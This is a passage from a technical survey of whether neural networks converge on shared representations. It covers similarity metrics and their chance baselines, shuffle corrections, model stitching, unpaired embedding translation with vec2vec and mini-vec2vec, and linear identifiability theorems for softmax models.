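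Huh and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence. The highest score between vision and language was 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the gap is noise or real disagreement. The derivation requires observations that lose no information, but a caption omits most of what is in a photograph. More detailed captions did raise the scores. They had first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even within a single modality. They preferred mKNN partly because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

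### How width and depth raise the scores

Gröger and colleagues show that CKA grows with the width of a layer even when two representations are unrelated. Suppose X and Y each contain the activations of d neurons on n inputs, and every neuron is independent noise with variance 1. The covariance between a neuron in X and a neuron in Y is zero on average, but in a sample of n inputs it fluctuates with variance 1/(n − 1). CKA's numerator is the sum of the squares of all d² of these covariances, or about d²/n. Its denominator is the product of the norms of X's and Y's own covariance matrices. Each norm is about √d when there are many more inputs than neurons, so the denominator is about d and the CKA expected by chance is about d/n.

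In wider layers, sampling noise also raises the denominator, and chance CKA is closer to d/(n + d) for n inputs and d neurons. With 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.09 for 100 neurons, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.89 for 8,192. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their baselines are lower but still tend to rise with width.

This happens because any two inputs are nearly perpendicular in a very wide layer of this kind, so both tables of inner products look like the same diagonal matrix. The problem remains even when the networks really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for two Gaussian representations with a shared signal, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows with the number of inputs fixed, however weak the signal.

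The mKNN score expected by chance does not depend on width. If two networks' representations of n inputs are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other. The expected share of common neighbours is the same, or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

Depth adds a second bias because researchers rarely know in advance which layers correspond, so they often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. With L and L′ layers, there are M = L · L′ comparisons. If the probability that any one score exceeds its mean μ by s is at most exp(−s²/2σ²), where σ measures how much the scores fluctuate, then the probability that at least one does so is at most M times this bound. The expected maximum is then at most μ plus a constant times σ√(log M).

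The inflation from taking the maximum score over M pairs of layers grows slowly with M. Going from 288 pairs (12 layers by 24) to 3,200 (40 by 80) raises √(log M) by only 19%, and neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller. But deeper models are usually wider too, and the extra width inflates the individual scores before the maximum is taken.

### Measuring chance by shuffling

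Instead of relying on formulas for chance similarity, Gröger and colleagues estimate it from the data:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, using the same shuffle at every layer, and find the highest score again. Repeat this K times.
3. Sort T together with the K shuffled scores and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold t. With K = 500, this is the 476th of 501 values.
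4. Report (T − t)/(1 − t), or zero if T is below t.

For example, a raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a raw mKNN of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.14. A perfect score remains 1. If the images and captions are unrelated, the corrected score will be above zero at most 5% of the time. This holds only if the inputs are interchangeable, so a dataset with groups of related images needs shuffles that preserve the group structure.

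The second step has to repeat the search over layers. In simulations with unrelated networks, Gröger and colleagues found that correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave deeper networks higher scores.

### Trends before and after the correction

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to the original setting of 1,024 image–caption pairs. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, for a total of 204 model pairs. The ratio of neurons to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. For each metric, they correlated a language model's rank in predicting text with its similarity to the vision models.

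| Metric | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that networks are converging on the same local neighbourhoods but not on a common global geometry, and call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it because two networks with the same geometry also have the same neighbours.

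The correction removes much of the trend in the global metrics, but some global similarity remains. All 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance under both CKA and mKNN. Landau and Keren suggest that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. This is a fair reading of the trend in CKA, but less fair for the alignment itself. A correlation also measures how consistently scores rise with capability, not how much they rise, which may be why Huh and colleagues described the trend in CKA as very weak.

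Gröger and colleagues also tested whether networks agree on how far away the neighbours are. They used CKA with a Gaussian kernel so narrow that only very close inputs counted, and for most pairs of models the result was indistinguishable from chance. This result is hard to interpret because the raw scores were close to 1, as we would expect if almost no two inputs were close enough to count and both kernel matrices were nearly diagonal. If so, the test had little to compare and could have missed real agreement.

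Two replies from 2026 question whether the global trend disappears. Shi and colleagues tested 136 pairs of models. After correction, the correlation for CKA fell only from 0.49 to 0.43 and the one for mKNN stayed at 0.52, so the Aristotelian pattern was absent by their preregistered criterion. However, they reproduced the loss of the CKA trend within three families of language models.

Their results for unbiased CKA are harder to reconcile with the earlier ones. Unbiased CKA already subtracts the chance value, so shuffling should change little. Shi and colleagues found that the score fell only from 0.37 to 0.36 over 187 pairs, but Gröger and colleagues had found that it fell from 0.65 to −0.01 with the same estimator. The size of the effect evidently depends on which models are sampled, and perhaps on details of the procedure that nobody has yet isolated.

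*The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) defends global convergence more directly. It applies the same kind of shuffling to a low-dimensional summary of each representation and reports that similarity remains after this correction in all 25 within-modality pairs of networks tested. The shared part was a single dominant direction in language models and a block of several dimensions in vision models. These results don't show that similarity extends across modalities or grows with scale. They are compatible with those of Gröger and colleagues, who also found significant global similarity in every pair they tested.

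### Separating relations from distances

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that switching from mKNN to CKA changes two things at once. The scale changes from local to global, and the comparison changes from using only which inputs are neighbours to using numerical similarities. They therefore built four measures, which compare either relations alone or relations and distances, at either a local or a global scale.

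The study used mKNN for local relations and the *minimum spanning tree* for global ones. This tree is the shortest set of links that connects all n inputs without forming a loop, and it always has n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. In the lamp example, network A's tree must include the link from north to south, because that is its shortest distance. Network C's tree uses three sides of the square and never a diagonal, so the trees share at most two of their three links. The overlap expected by chance is about 2/n, or 0.2% for 1,024 inputs. As with mKNN, this chance level doesn't depend on network width.

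You et al. used the same 204 pairs and the same correction. Every pair had significantly more tree overlap than chance, and overlap generally rose with the size of both models. The overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mKNN. They conclude that the convergence of relations extends to the global scale.

"Global" may be too strong a word for what the tree measures. A tree must connect separate clusters, which neighbour lists need not do, as You and colleagues prove with an example. But the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour (barring ties), so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour links, and the few long links between clusters hardly affect the score. Some of the correlation with mKNN therefore follows from how the tree is constructed.

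The distance-aware versions keep the same neighbours and links but give each shared neighbour or link a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is r^(−1/τ), where r is the ratio of the link's longer distance to its shorter one after each network's distances are rescaled to a common size, and τ sets the strictness. At τ = 1, a link that is twice as long in one network as in the other has a weight of one half. At τ = 0.1, a 7% difference in length reduces the weight to one half.

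| τ | Mismatch that halves the weight | Score kept, neighbours | Score kept, tree | Significant pairs, neighbours | Significant pairs, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 85.6% | 83.0% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.1 | 7.2% | 39.2% | 34.9% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 204 | 201 |
| 0.001 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 204 | 174 |
| 0.0001 | 0.007% | 0.08% | 0.2% | 183 | 82 |

The scores fall at almost the same rate at both scales, which supports the claim that the important contrast is between relations and distances. But the fall itself is not very informative, because any mismatch will drive the score to zero if the test is strict enough. If the logarithms of the ratios followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.16, the expected weight would be 1/(1 + 0.16/τ), or 86%, 38%, 5.9% and 0.6% in the first four rows, which is close to the observed values. A typical mismatch of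 about 17% could therefore account for most of the decline. Distances in high-dimensional spaces are often similar to begin with, so a mismatch of this size doesn't necessarily indicate good agreement.

Scores must fall when distances count, so You and colleagues also tested whether larger models still agree more under those conditions. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and local agreement was 0.91 for relations alone, 0.74 at τ = 1 and 0.29 at the strictest setting. For the tree, it fell from 0.77 to 0.65 to 0.13. The trends with vision model size also weakened, and all four declines across the distance-aware settings were statistically significant. Shrinking all the scores uniformly could not weaken the correlations, because the scores would stay in the same order. The researchers found the same pattern with another distance measure and in 143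 pairs of video and language models.

### Larger samples and newer models

All of these comparisons between images and text use about a thousand inputs. With so few, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the sample and may not be very similar to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, drew the neighbours from a larger pool of as many as 15 million images and captions.

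For one vision model and one language model, mKNN with k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The score remained stable when k was kept at 1% of the pool. Koepke and colleagues illustrate the effect of pool size with photographs of cars. In a small pool, both networks may match a car with the only other car in the pool. In a large pool, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

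Agreement between models within a modality fell much less, so the difficulty of matching neighbours in a large pool does not seem to explain the cross-modal drop on its own. Two language models of different sizes shared 59% to 62% of their single nearest neighbours at every pool size up to a million, and two vision models shared 35% to 45%. This is strong evidence that the fine structure of each modality is real and that the modalities organise it differently. It also changes the meaning of the Aristotelian result, because the "local" agreement that survived the correction was agreement about broad categories.

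The tendency for more capable models to align more closely has the same limit. Among a million candidates, better language models no longer agreed more with vision models when the comparison used each item's 10 nearest neighbors, although they still did when it used the nearest 1% of the pool. Koepke and colleagues also extended the original comparison to 55 language models. When they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average would have. The old trend partly continued on two measures closer to text prediction. However, they kept the vision models fixed, so improving both language and vision models might still raise the scores.

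Poor captions explain only part of the gap between modalities. Koepke and colleagues had another model write captions of up to 500 words, and agreement rose but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a standard set of labelled photographs, vision and language models were then 83–92% as similar to each other as vision models were among themselves under CKA, but only 51–58% as similar under RSA, which compares the order of all the distances. Keeping only the three largest components of each representation raised the RSA score from 0.55 to 0.75. The modalities seem to share a few dominant directions, which CKA weights heavily, and to differ in much of the rest.

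### How much freedom neighbour agreement leaves

Two representations that are the same up to rotation have identical distances between all inputs. But the corrected evidence across modalities supports only partial agreement about which inputs are close, mostly at the level of broad categories, and the agreement weakens as the test becomes finer or takes distances into account. The evidence is stronger within a modality. Koepke and colleagues found RSA scores of about 0.95 between vision models of the same family and 0.82 between families, although these scores compare the order of distances and not the distances themselves.

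Two representations could agree perfectly on nearest neighbours and still differ by far more than a rotation. For example, 300 photographs of a room might form three tight clusters of 100, one for each position of the lamp (west, centre or east). Each photograph's ten nearest neighbours would then be in its own cluster, so we could move and rotate each cluster separately without changing any neighbour list, as long as the clusters stayed well apart. Three independent rotations have three times as many free parameters as a single rotation of the whole representation, and the positions of the clusters are free as well.

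Some of these changes would even make a linear readout fail. Suppose one network places the clusters along a line at −1, 0 and 1, so that the coordinate gives the lamp's eastward position. A second network has the same clusters but places the central one at 2. Their mKNN is exactly 1, and their spanning trees differ in at most two of 299 links. Yet no weighted sum of the second network's activations, even with a constant added, puts the centre between west and east. So neighbour agreement doesn't guarantee equivalence up to an invertible linear map either.

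Real data have fewer clean gaps, and agreement on ever finer neighbourhoods would restrict the map between two representations much more. If inputs filled the space densely, a smooth map that preserved every point's nearest neighbours would have to turn tiny spheres into tiny spheres, so at each point it could only rotate, reflect and rescale. But this fine-grained agreement between images and text nearly vanished when the pool grew to 15 million.

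## Can one network's representation be translated into another's?

One way to test whether a network's representation can be translated into another's is to fit a map from the first network's activations to the second's and check whether the map's output can replace the second network's own activations. This is more direct than a similarity score, which measures agreement but doesn't provide a translation. Whether the map passes depends on what its output is needed for, and the oldest version of the test is too easy.

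### Stitching and relative representations

*Model stitching*, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, joins the first layers of one network (the sender) to the last layers of another (the receiver). Both networks stay frozen, and only a small layer connecting them, usually a linear map plus a constant, is trained. If the combined network performs about as well as the receiver did alone, the two representations count as compatible. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues took successful stitches as evidence that all good networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

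In one experiment in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched a sender network trained only to classify patches of plain colour to a receiver trained only to classify grey handwritten digits. After they trained the connecting layer on colour patches, the combined network classified the patches with 100% accuracy, compared with the receiver's 99% on digits. They then replaced the sender with random noise arranged in one cluster per class. When they stitched this noise into the later layers of an ImageNet classifier, it was classified with 97% to 100% accuracy, compared with the classifier's 76% on real photographs.

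They attribute these results to clustering. The connecting layer is trained on class labels, so it only has to send each cluster to a place where the receiving network outputs the desired label. A linear map can send linearly independent cluster centres anywhere, whatever the clusters represent. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself so that it labelled every 7 as an 8.

Part of the problem is the training signal. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that stitches trained on the task produce activations unlike those the receiver normally gets, and can make a layer appear more similar to other layers than to itself. It recommends *direct matching*, which trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own activations on the same inputs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* points out that direct matching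 can be too strict, because it penalises errors that would not change the output of the receiver's later layers. But it is closer to what extraction needs, since a map that only gets the class right may have lost the other information in the representation.

*Relative representations*, which Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoid fitting a map. They describe each input z by its similarity to a fixed set of anchors a₁, …, aₖ, which are inputs that both networks have processed:

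r(z) = [sim(E(z), E(a₁)), …, sim(E(z), E(aₖ))]

Here E is the network's embedding function and sim is usually the cosine. In the lamp example, suppose the anchors are the east and north photographs, and a fifth photograph shows the lamp about 37 degrees north of east. Network A places this photograph at (1.6, 0.6) and network B places it at (0.71, 1.56). Its relative representation is (0.94, 0.35) in both networks, but (0.8, 0.6) in network C. Relative representations therefore remove a rotation but not a stretch. They also require anchors that someone has already paired.

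### Translating text embeddings without pairs

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for pairs. It considers an attacker who has stolen a database of text embeddings (vectors that each represent a passage of text) but has neither the texts nor the encoder that produced the vectors. The attacker can run a different encoder on any text. The paper's method, *vec2vec*, learns to translate the stolen vectors into that encoder's space.

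Each vector passes through an input adapter for its own encoder, a backbone that both encoders share, and an output adapter for the target encoder. The training data are a million embeddings from each encoder, computed from different texts. Training combines four requirements:

- Discriminators, networks that learn to tell real vectors from translated ones, should be unable to do so. Others should be unable to tell which encoder a vector came from once it is in the shared space.
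- A vector that passes through the shared space and back to its own encoder's space should return unchanged.
- So should a vector that the method translates into the other encoder's space and back again.
- Translation should preserve the inner products between vectors.

A map could satisfy the first three requirements and still match the wrong texts if it scrambled them reversibly and gave the translated vectors the right overall distribution. The fourth requirement rules out most such maps. When Jha and colleagues dropped it for one pair of encoders, the share of passages matched correctly fell from 91% to zero. Dropping either the round trip between encoders or the discriminators in the shared space also reduced the share to zero.

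They tested translation between five text encoders in all 20 directions. They split 65,536 new passages into batches of 8,192 and checked whether each translated vector was closer to the target encoder's vector for the same passage than to its vector for any other passage in the batch. This was true for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the direction. The six directions between the three encoders built on BERT were easy, because those encoders' vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. But the range was also 82% to 100% for the other 14 directions, where untranslated vectors did no better than chance.

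The average cosine between the translated and true vectors was 0.74 to 0.92, but this figure is less informative. In one direction, a baseline method reached the same cosine as vec2vec, 0.83, but matched essentially no passages correctly, while vec2vec matched 84%. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) explains that an encoder's vectors share an average component, which makes up roughly 30% to 70% of their length. A translation can therefore have a high cosine just by pointing towards the average.

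The translations worked well on tweets, matching at least 87% of 800 tweets correctly in 18 of the 20 directions. On medical records, the share of correct matches ranged from 1% to 60% in the 14 harder directions. Translation between two of the encoders and CLIP, whose text encoder was trained alongside an image encoder, almost always failed, even though the test inputs were texts. Training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several runs. The share of correct matches rose from 1% with 10,000 vectors from the unknown encoder to 81% with 50,000.

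Dar's method, *mini-vec2vec*, replaces the adversarial training with a few classical steps:

1. Subtract the average from each set of vectors and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Group each set into 20 clusters and compute the cosine between every two cluster centres. Then look for the one-to-one matching of centres that makes the two tables of cosines agree best.
3. Use the matched centres as anchors and compute relative representations. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to get 30 sets of anchors, because any one matching may be wrong.
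4. Pair each vector from the first encoder with the average of the 50 vectors from the second that have the most similar relative representations. Fit the best rotation to these pairs by Procrustes.
5. Apply the rotation, find new neighbours directly in the target space and refit, 50 to 100 times. Finish with one correction based on 500 clusters.

Each refit averages the old matrix with the new rotation, so the final map is linear but only approximately a rotation.

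| | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Nonlinear network | One matrix, close to a rotation |
| Training vectors per encoder | 1 million | About 26,000 |
| Correct match ranked first among 8,192 | 82–100% | 96–100% |
| Average cosine with the true vector | 0.74–0.92 | 0.49–0.71, after removing the average |
| Running time | 1–7 days on a GPU | Under ten minutes on a CPU |

For one pair of encoders, gtr and gte, mini-vec2vec often found a poorer solution, with about 90% of matches correct. Using 30 clusters made this rarer but did not eliminate it.

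### Why pairs can be unnecessary

A computer can work out which vector corresponds to which without ever seeing a matching pair, provided the cloud of points is irregular enough. Suppose we have the first four points of networks A and B without labels. Four orthogonal maps place A's diamond exactly onto B's, because a diamond looks the same after a half turn or a reflection in either of its axes. A square, like network C's, would fit onto a copy of itself in eight ways. Adding the fifth photograph leaves only one map in each case, because any other map would put the fifth point where the target has no point.

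The shape of a cloud determines the rotation between two copies only if no rotation or reflection other than the identity maps the cloud onto itself. An *isotropic Gaussian*, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction, fails this condition. Its density depends only on the distance from the centre, so every rotation fits equally well, and collecting more points would not help. If the spread is different along each axis, the longest axis of one cloud must match the longest axis of the other, with the remaining axes matched in order of length. A Gaussian cloud still allows a sign flip on each axis, which gives 2ᵈ candidates in d dimensions. In a non-Gaussian cloud, asymmetries such as skew can settle the signs.

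*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a version of this for whitened embeddings. After whitening, the averages and covariances of unpaired samples contain no information about the rotation, although d pairs in general position determine it completely. Without pairs, the rotation has to be inferred from finer structure, such as the cosines between cluster centres that mini-vec2vec uses. If all the centres were equally far apart, every matching would score the same, so the method could not identify the correct one.

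The irregularity must also belong to the distribution, not just to the sample. If two networks embed the same thousand texts, even a Gaussian cloud has accidental gaps and clumps that appear in both copies and could reveal the rotation. If they embed different texts, as in vec2vec, those gaps and clumps differ, and only structure in the distribution itself helps. This may be one reason these methods need tens of thousands of vectors.

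Both clouds must also have nearly the same shape, which is harder to achieve across modalities. Balestriero and LeCun used a method by Schnaus and colleagues to align an image encoder with several text encoders without using matched image-caption pairs. Their best text encoder had learned to give similar embeddings to different descriptions of the same image. On one set of photographs and captions, it ranked the correct caption first for 16.4% of images on average, compared with 0.1% by chance, but results varied widely between runs. No other kind of text encoder they tried exceeded 0.3%. On a larger dataset, several kinds of encoder aligned well by a looser measure, but about 730 of the 40,504 captions (1.8%) still lay closer to an image than its own caption did.

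### How close is the map to a rotation?

An inaccurate map can still find the right match among thousands of candidates. Random directions in such high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular, so a translated vector can be well off target and still be closer to the right vector than to any other. The final cosines in mini-vec2vec correspond to angles of 45 to 61 degrees between translation and target. For vectors of length 1, the squared cosine is the share of the target's squared length that lies along the translation, which here is only about a quarter to a half. A near-rotation therefore aligns text encoders well enough to match individual passages, but the encoders are far from rotated copies of each other.

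*DuoJEPA* (Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues, 2026) seems to provide stronger evidence for a rotation. The team trained one encoder on chest radiographs and another on the accompanying reports, then fitted maps between the two on 1,859 held-out pairs. A single rotation with one overall scale factor placed the correct report among the ten closest of 202 candidates for 77.2% of radiographs, and the correct radiograph among the ten closest for 79.7% of reports. An unconstrained linear map scored 74.8% and 77.7%, and chance is about 5%.

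The rotation's advantage is five radiographs and four reports, well within the sampling error. A linear map also has twice as many parameters to estimate from the same pairs, so it could do worse even if the true relationship included some stretching. Gokmen and colleagues fitted the maps to 8,000 pairs of optical and radar satellite images, and there the linear map was slightly better (83.0% and 85.5%, against 82.8% and 83.8%). The rotation still captured most of what any linear map could.

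However, the two encoders did not learn independently. Each has an extra layer that translates its output into the other's space, and training rewards both encoders when the translation picks out the correct partner. Training can therefore make each encoder's output easier to translate, even though the objective never compares the two spaces directly. For this reason, Gokmen and colleagues also trained the two satellite encoders without the translation objective.

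| Satellite encoders, shorter training | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Trained together | 70.4% / 69.5% | – |
| Trained separately | 7.1% / 11.4% | 31.7% / 27.8% |

The scores are the percentage of images whose partner was among the ten closest of 4,000, so chance is 0.25%. The separately trained encoders clearly share some structure, but a rotation captures much less of it than a linear map does. The control is a single run that also differed in one other training setting. Even so, joint training probably produced most of the near-rotation, and the 77.2% and 79.7% scores should not count as evidence that independent networks converge up to rotation.

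Balestriero and LeCun predict such a relationship for separately trained encoders, but only under conditions that Gokmen and colleagues' encoders don't meet. Their theorem covers idealised *joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs), which learn to give similar embeddings to related inputs, and it requires those inputs to be two observations of the same scene, such as two photographs or two captions. Gokmen and colleagues' encoders learned from fragments of a single observation, such as two crops of one image.

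When Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders on multiple descriptions of each image, a rotation did transfer better than an unrestricted linear map. They used each map to feed image embeddings into a caption generator trained only on text. Both maps were fitted to 30,000 pairs from one dataset. The linear map produced slightly better captions on that dataset (0.531 against 0.504 on a standard score) but much worse ones on another (0.635 against 0.802). Its extra freedom seems to have mostly fitted peculiarities of the first dataset. However, the images and text were not entirely independent, because an image captioner had written most of the web text used to train the strongest encoders. In an earlier version trained on human captions, the average cosine between a rotated image embedding and its caption's embedding was only about 0.3.

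### What translation leaves open

Extracting a world model requires knowing both how two networks' representations map onto each other and what their directions mean, and even a perfect translation provides only the map. Suppose network B is network A rotated by 45 degrees, so that A's first axis corresponds to a diagonal in B. If someone renamed the compass points so that north became "east", both networks and the map between them would stay the same, but a different direction would now mean "east".

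In vec2vec, the known encoder makes it possible to interpret the translated vectors. Jha and colleagues could run that encoder on the names of diseases, for example, and see which names had vectors closest to the translated vector of a medical record. For some pairs of encoders, they recovered some information from as many as 80% of a sample of emails. Without access to either encoder, the same translation between two stolen databases would not have revealed what any vector was about.

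It is tempting to think that aligning more networks would eventually settle the matter. Suppose that M networks have representations X₁, …, X_M of the same inputs, and that Tᵢⱼ is the map from network i to network j. Suppose also that the maps are exact, so that Xⱼ = XᵢTᵢⱼ, and consistent, so that going from i to j and then to k is the same as going directly, or TᵢⱼTⱼₖ = Tᵢₖ. We can then use the first network's representation as a shared space S, because every other representation is

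Xᵢ = S T₁ᵢ

But for any map G in the transformation class, SG is an equally good shared space:

Xᵢ = (SG)(G⁻¹T₁ᵢ)

The new maps out of the shared space imply the same translations between networks as before, because G cancels:

(G⁻¹T₁ᵢ)⁻¹(G⁻¹T₁ⱼ) = T₁ᵢ⁻¹GG⁻¹T₁ⱼ = T₁ᵢ⁻¹T₁ⱼ = Tᵢⱼ

So the representations and pairwise maps give no reason to prefer S to SG. The choice of G is also the only freedom in choosing the shared space. Let Pᵢ and P′ᵢ be the maps to network i from two shared spaces. If both sets of maps give the same translations between networks, then Pᵢ⁻¹Pⱼ = P′ᵢ⁻¹P′ⱼ for every i and j, which rearranges to PᵢP′ᵢ⁻¹ = PⱼP′ⱼ⁻¹. This product is therefore the same for every network, and it is the transformation G that turns one shared space into the other.

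A rotation of a 768-dimensional embedding has 294,528 free parameters. Before alignment, each of M networks has its own unknown orientation, so there are M times that many free parameters in total. The pairwise maps fix all but one of these orientations for any M, because each added network brings one unknown rotation and one map that determines it relative to the others. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem has the same structure. Each encoder learns a rotation of one common embedding, and rotating that embedding while adjusting the individual rotations to compensate changes nothing observable.

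We could choose an orientation by convention, for example by pointing the first coordinate along the direction of greatest variance. If the cloud of points were irregular, every investigator could make the same choice, but they would still need outside information to say what the first coordinate means.

Using more networks can help find the maps. Unpaired methods sometimes produce a wrong map, and composing the maps from A to B to C and back to A exposes some of these errors, because the combined map should return every point to where it started. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) reports that using collections of encoders makes unpaired alignment between vision and language reliable. The loop test misses errors that cancel around the loop, and it gives no information about G, which cancels in every loop.

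## When do equal predictions force equal representations?

A fitted map can show that two networks' representations match, but it doesn't explain why they should. A theorem partly explains this for one large family of networks. If two such networks make exactly the same predictions, and the possible answers are varied enough, their last hidden layers must agree up to an invertible linear transformation. However, separately trained networks never make exactly the same predictions, and their last hidden layers can be far from linearly related even when their predictions are close.

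### The linear identifiability theorem

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the theorem for networks whose output probabilities are a softmax of inner products:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here f(x) is the network's representation of the input x at its last hidden layer, a vector of d numbers. Each possible answer y has an output vector g(y) of the same length, and the sum runs over all answers y′. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token (a word or part of one). In an image classifier, g(y) holds the final layer's weights for class y. The family also includes *contrastive predictive coding*, in which a network must distinguish the patch that belongs to an image from distractors. A second network computes g(y) from each candidate patch.

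Suppose the lamp networks predict where the lamp will stand in the next photograph. Network C has the output vectors (2, 0) for east, (0, 2) for north, (−2, 0) for west and (0, −2) for south. It places the east photograph at (1, 0), so the inner products are 2, 0, −2 and 0, which give probabilities of 78% for east, 10% each for north and south, and 1% for west. Network A places the same photograph at (2, 0). But if the first coordinate of each of A's output vectors is half of C's, all the inner products are the same, and so are the predictions. Output vectors can cancel any invertible linear transformation of the representation in this way, and according to the theorem, they can't cancel any other difference.

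To prove this, suppose that two networks, (f, g) and (f′, g′), have the same d, and that the probability of each answer given each input is the same in both.

1. Pick a reference answer y₀ and divide p(y | x) by p(y₀ | x). The sums cancel, so the logarithm of this ratio, the *log-odds* of y against y₀, is f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. Equal probabilities give equal log-odds, so f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀)) for every x and y.
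3. Choose d answers for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix V. Build V′ from the same answers in the other network. The d equations then combine into Vᵀf(x) = V′ᵀf′(x).
4. Since V is square and has independent columns, it has an inverse. Therefore f(x) = T f′(x), where T = (Vᵀ)⁻¹V′ᵀ. The matrix T is the same for every input, and it is invertible if V′ is.

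Steps 3 and 4 rely on the *diversity condition*, which requires d answers whose difference vectors are independent in both networks. K answers have at most K − 1 independent differences, so K must be at least d + 1. Language models easily meet this minimum. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and between 768 and 1,600 dimensions, depending on its size. A classifier with ten classes and 512 dimensions doesn't meet it.

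The formula for T contains only output vectors. With west as the reference answer, the differences for east and north are (2, 0) and (1, 2) in network A, and (4, 0) and (2, 2) in network C. Putting these into the formula gives the map that doubles the first coordinate, which is how A differs from C. Translating between the representations of two language models with the same vocabulary and the same predictions would therefore need no paired texts, because the shared answers serve as anchors, which vec2vec did not have.

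Roeder and colleagues assume equal predictions rather than deriving them from training. Nelson and colleagues show that if the family of models is flexible enough to reach a unique best set of probabilities, every optimal training run produces those probabilities, even if they are not the true ones. The last hidden layer is then statistically identifiable up to an invertible linear transformation.

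Early experiments were qualitatively consistent with the theorem. Roeder and colleagues found that pairs of small image networks learned more linearly similar representations as training data increased and as the number of hidden units rose from 64 to 8,192. Across four sizes of GPT-2, representations were more linearly similar at the last hidden layer than at three earlier layers that the theorem does not cover.

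Even in the ideal case, the theorem leaves distances free, as networks A and C show.

### Directions that the output ignores

The theorem requires that the output vectors use every dimension and that the two networks have the same number of dimensions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops both requirements for models that predict the next token.

Suppose network C had a third neuron, and every output vector gave it a weight of zero. The neuron's activation could encode the time of day, the square of the lamp's eastward position, or just be noise, without changing any prediction. Two such networks could therefore make identical predictions even if their third neurons had no linear relation.

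Marconato and colleagues therefore split the representation into a part that contributes to the inner products and a part that does not, and they split the differences between output vectors in the same way. They prove that two networks make the same predictions exactly when invertible linear maps relate the contributing parts and leave the inner products unchanged. The remaining parts can differ in any way, including in their number of dimensions.

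The number of dimensions in the contributing part is the network's *effective complexity*. It equals the rank of the table of log-odds, which has a row for each input and a column for each answer. All networks with the same predictions share this number, however wide they are. A layer may also hold information about the world that the current prediction doesn't use. Equal predictions don't constrain how the layer encodes that information, which matters for extracting a world model.

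The paper's title refers to a consequence for linear properties, which many researchers have found in language models. For example, take a text s followed by a query q, such as "Is the text written in English?". A model represents the query linearly if a fixed matrix W and a fixed vector b turn its representation of s alone into its representation of s followed by q:

f(s followed by q) = W f(s) + b

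The equation only has to hold along the directions that matter for the reply. If those directions distinguish "yes" from "no", a linear readout of f(s), taken before the query appears, recovers the relative probabilities of the two replies.

When the diversity condition holds, an equivalent network f′ with f = T f′ must have the same property, because

f′(s followed by q) = T⁻¹WT f′(s) + T⁻¹b

The matrix and vector have changed, but the relation is still linear with a constant added, so either every network with these predictions represents the query linearly or none does. Marconato and colleagues prove the same result without assuming diversity, as long as the property involves only directions that contribute to the predictions.

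Parallel directions are a second case. In many models, the difference between the output vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is nearly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the contributing directions, the two differences are parallel exactly when the log-odds of "easy" against "easiest" are the same multiple of the log-odds of "lucky" against "luckiest" in every context. Equivalent networks assign the same probabilities, so they share this kind of parallelism too.

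The angles between directions, however, can differ. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular in network C, but the corresponding directions in network A, (2, 1) and (2, −1), are only 53 degrees apart. An investigator who reads meaning into the angle between two concepts is therefore relying on something the predictions don't determine.

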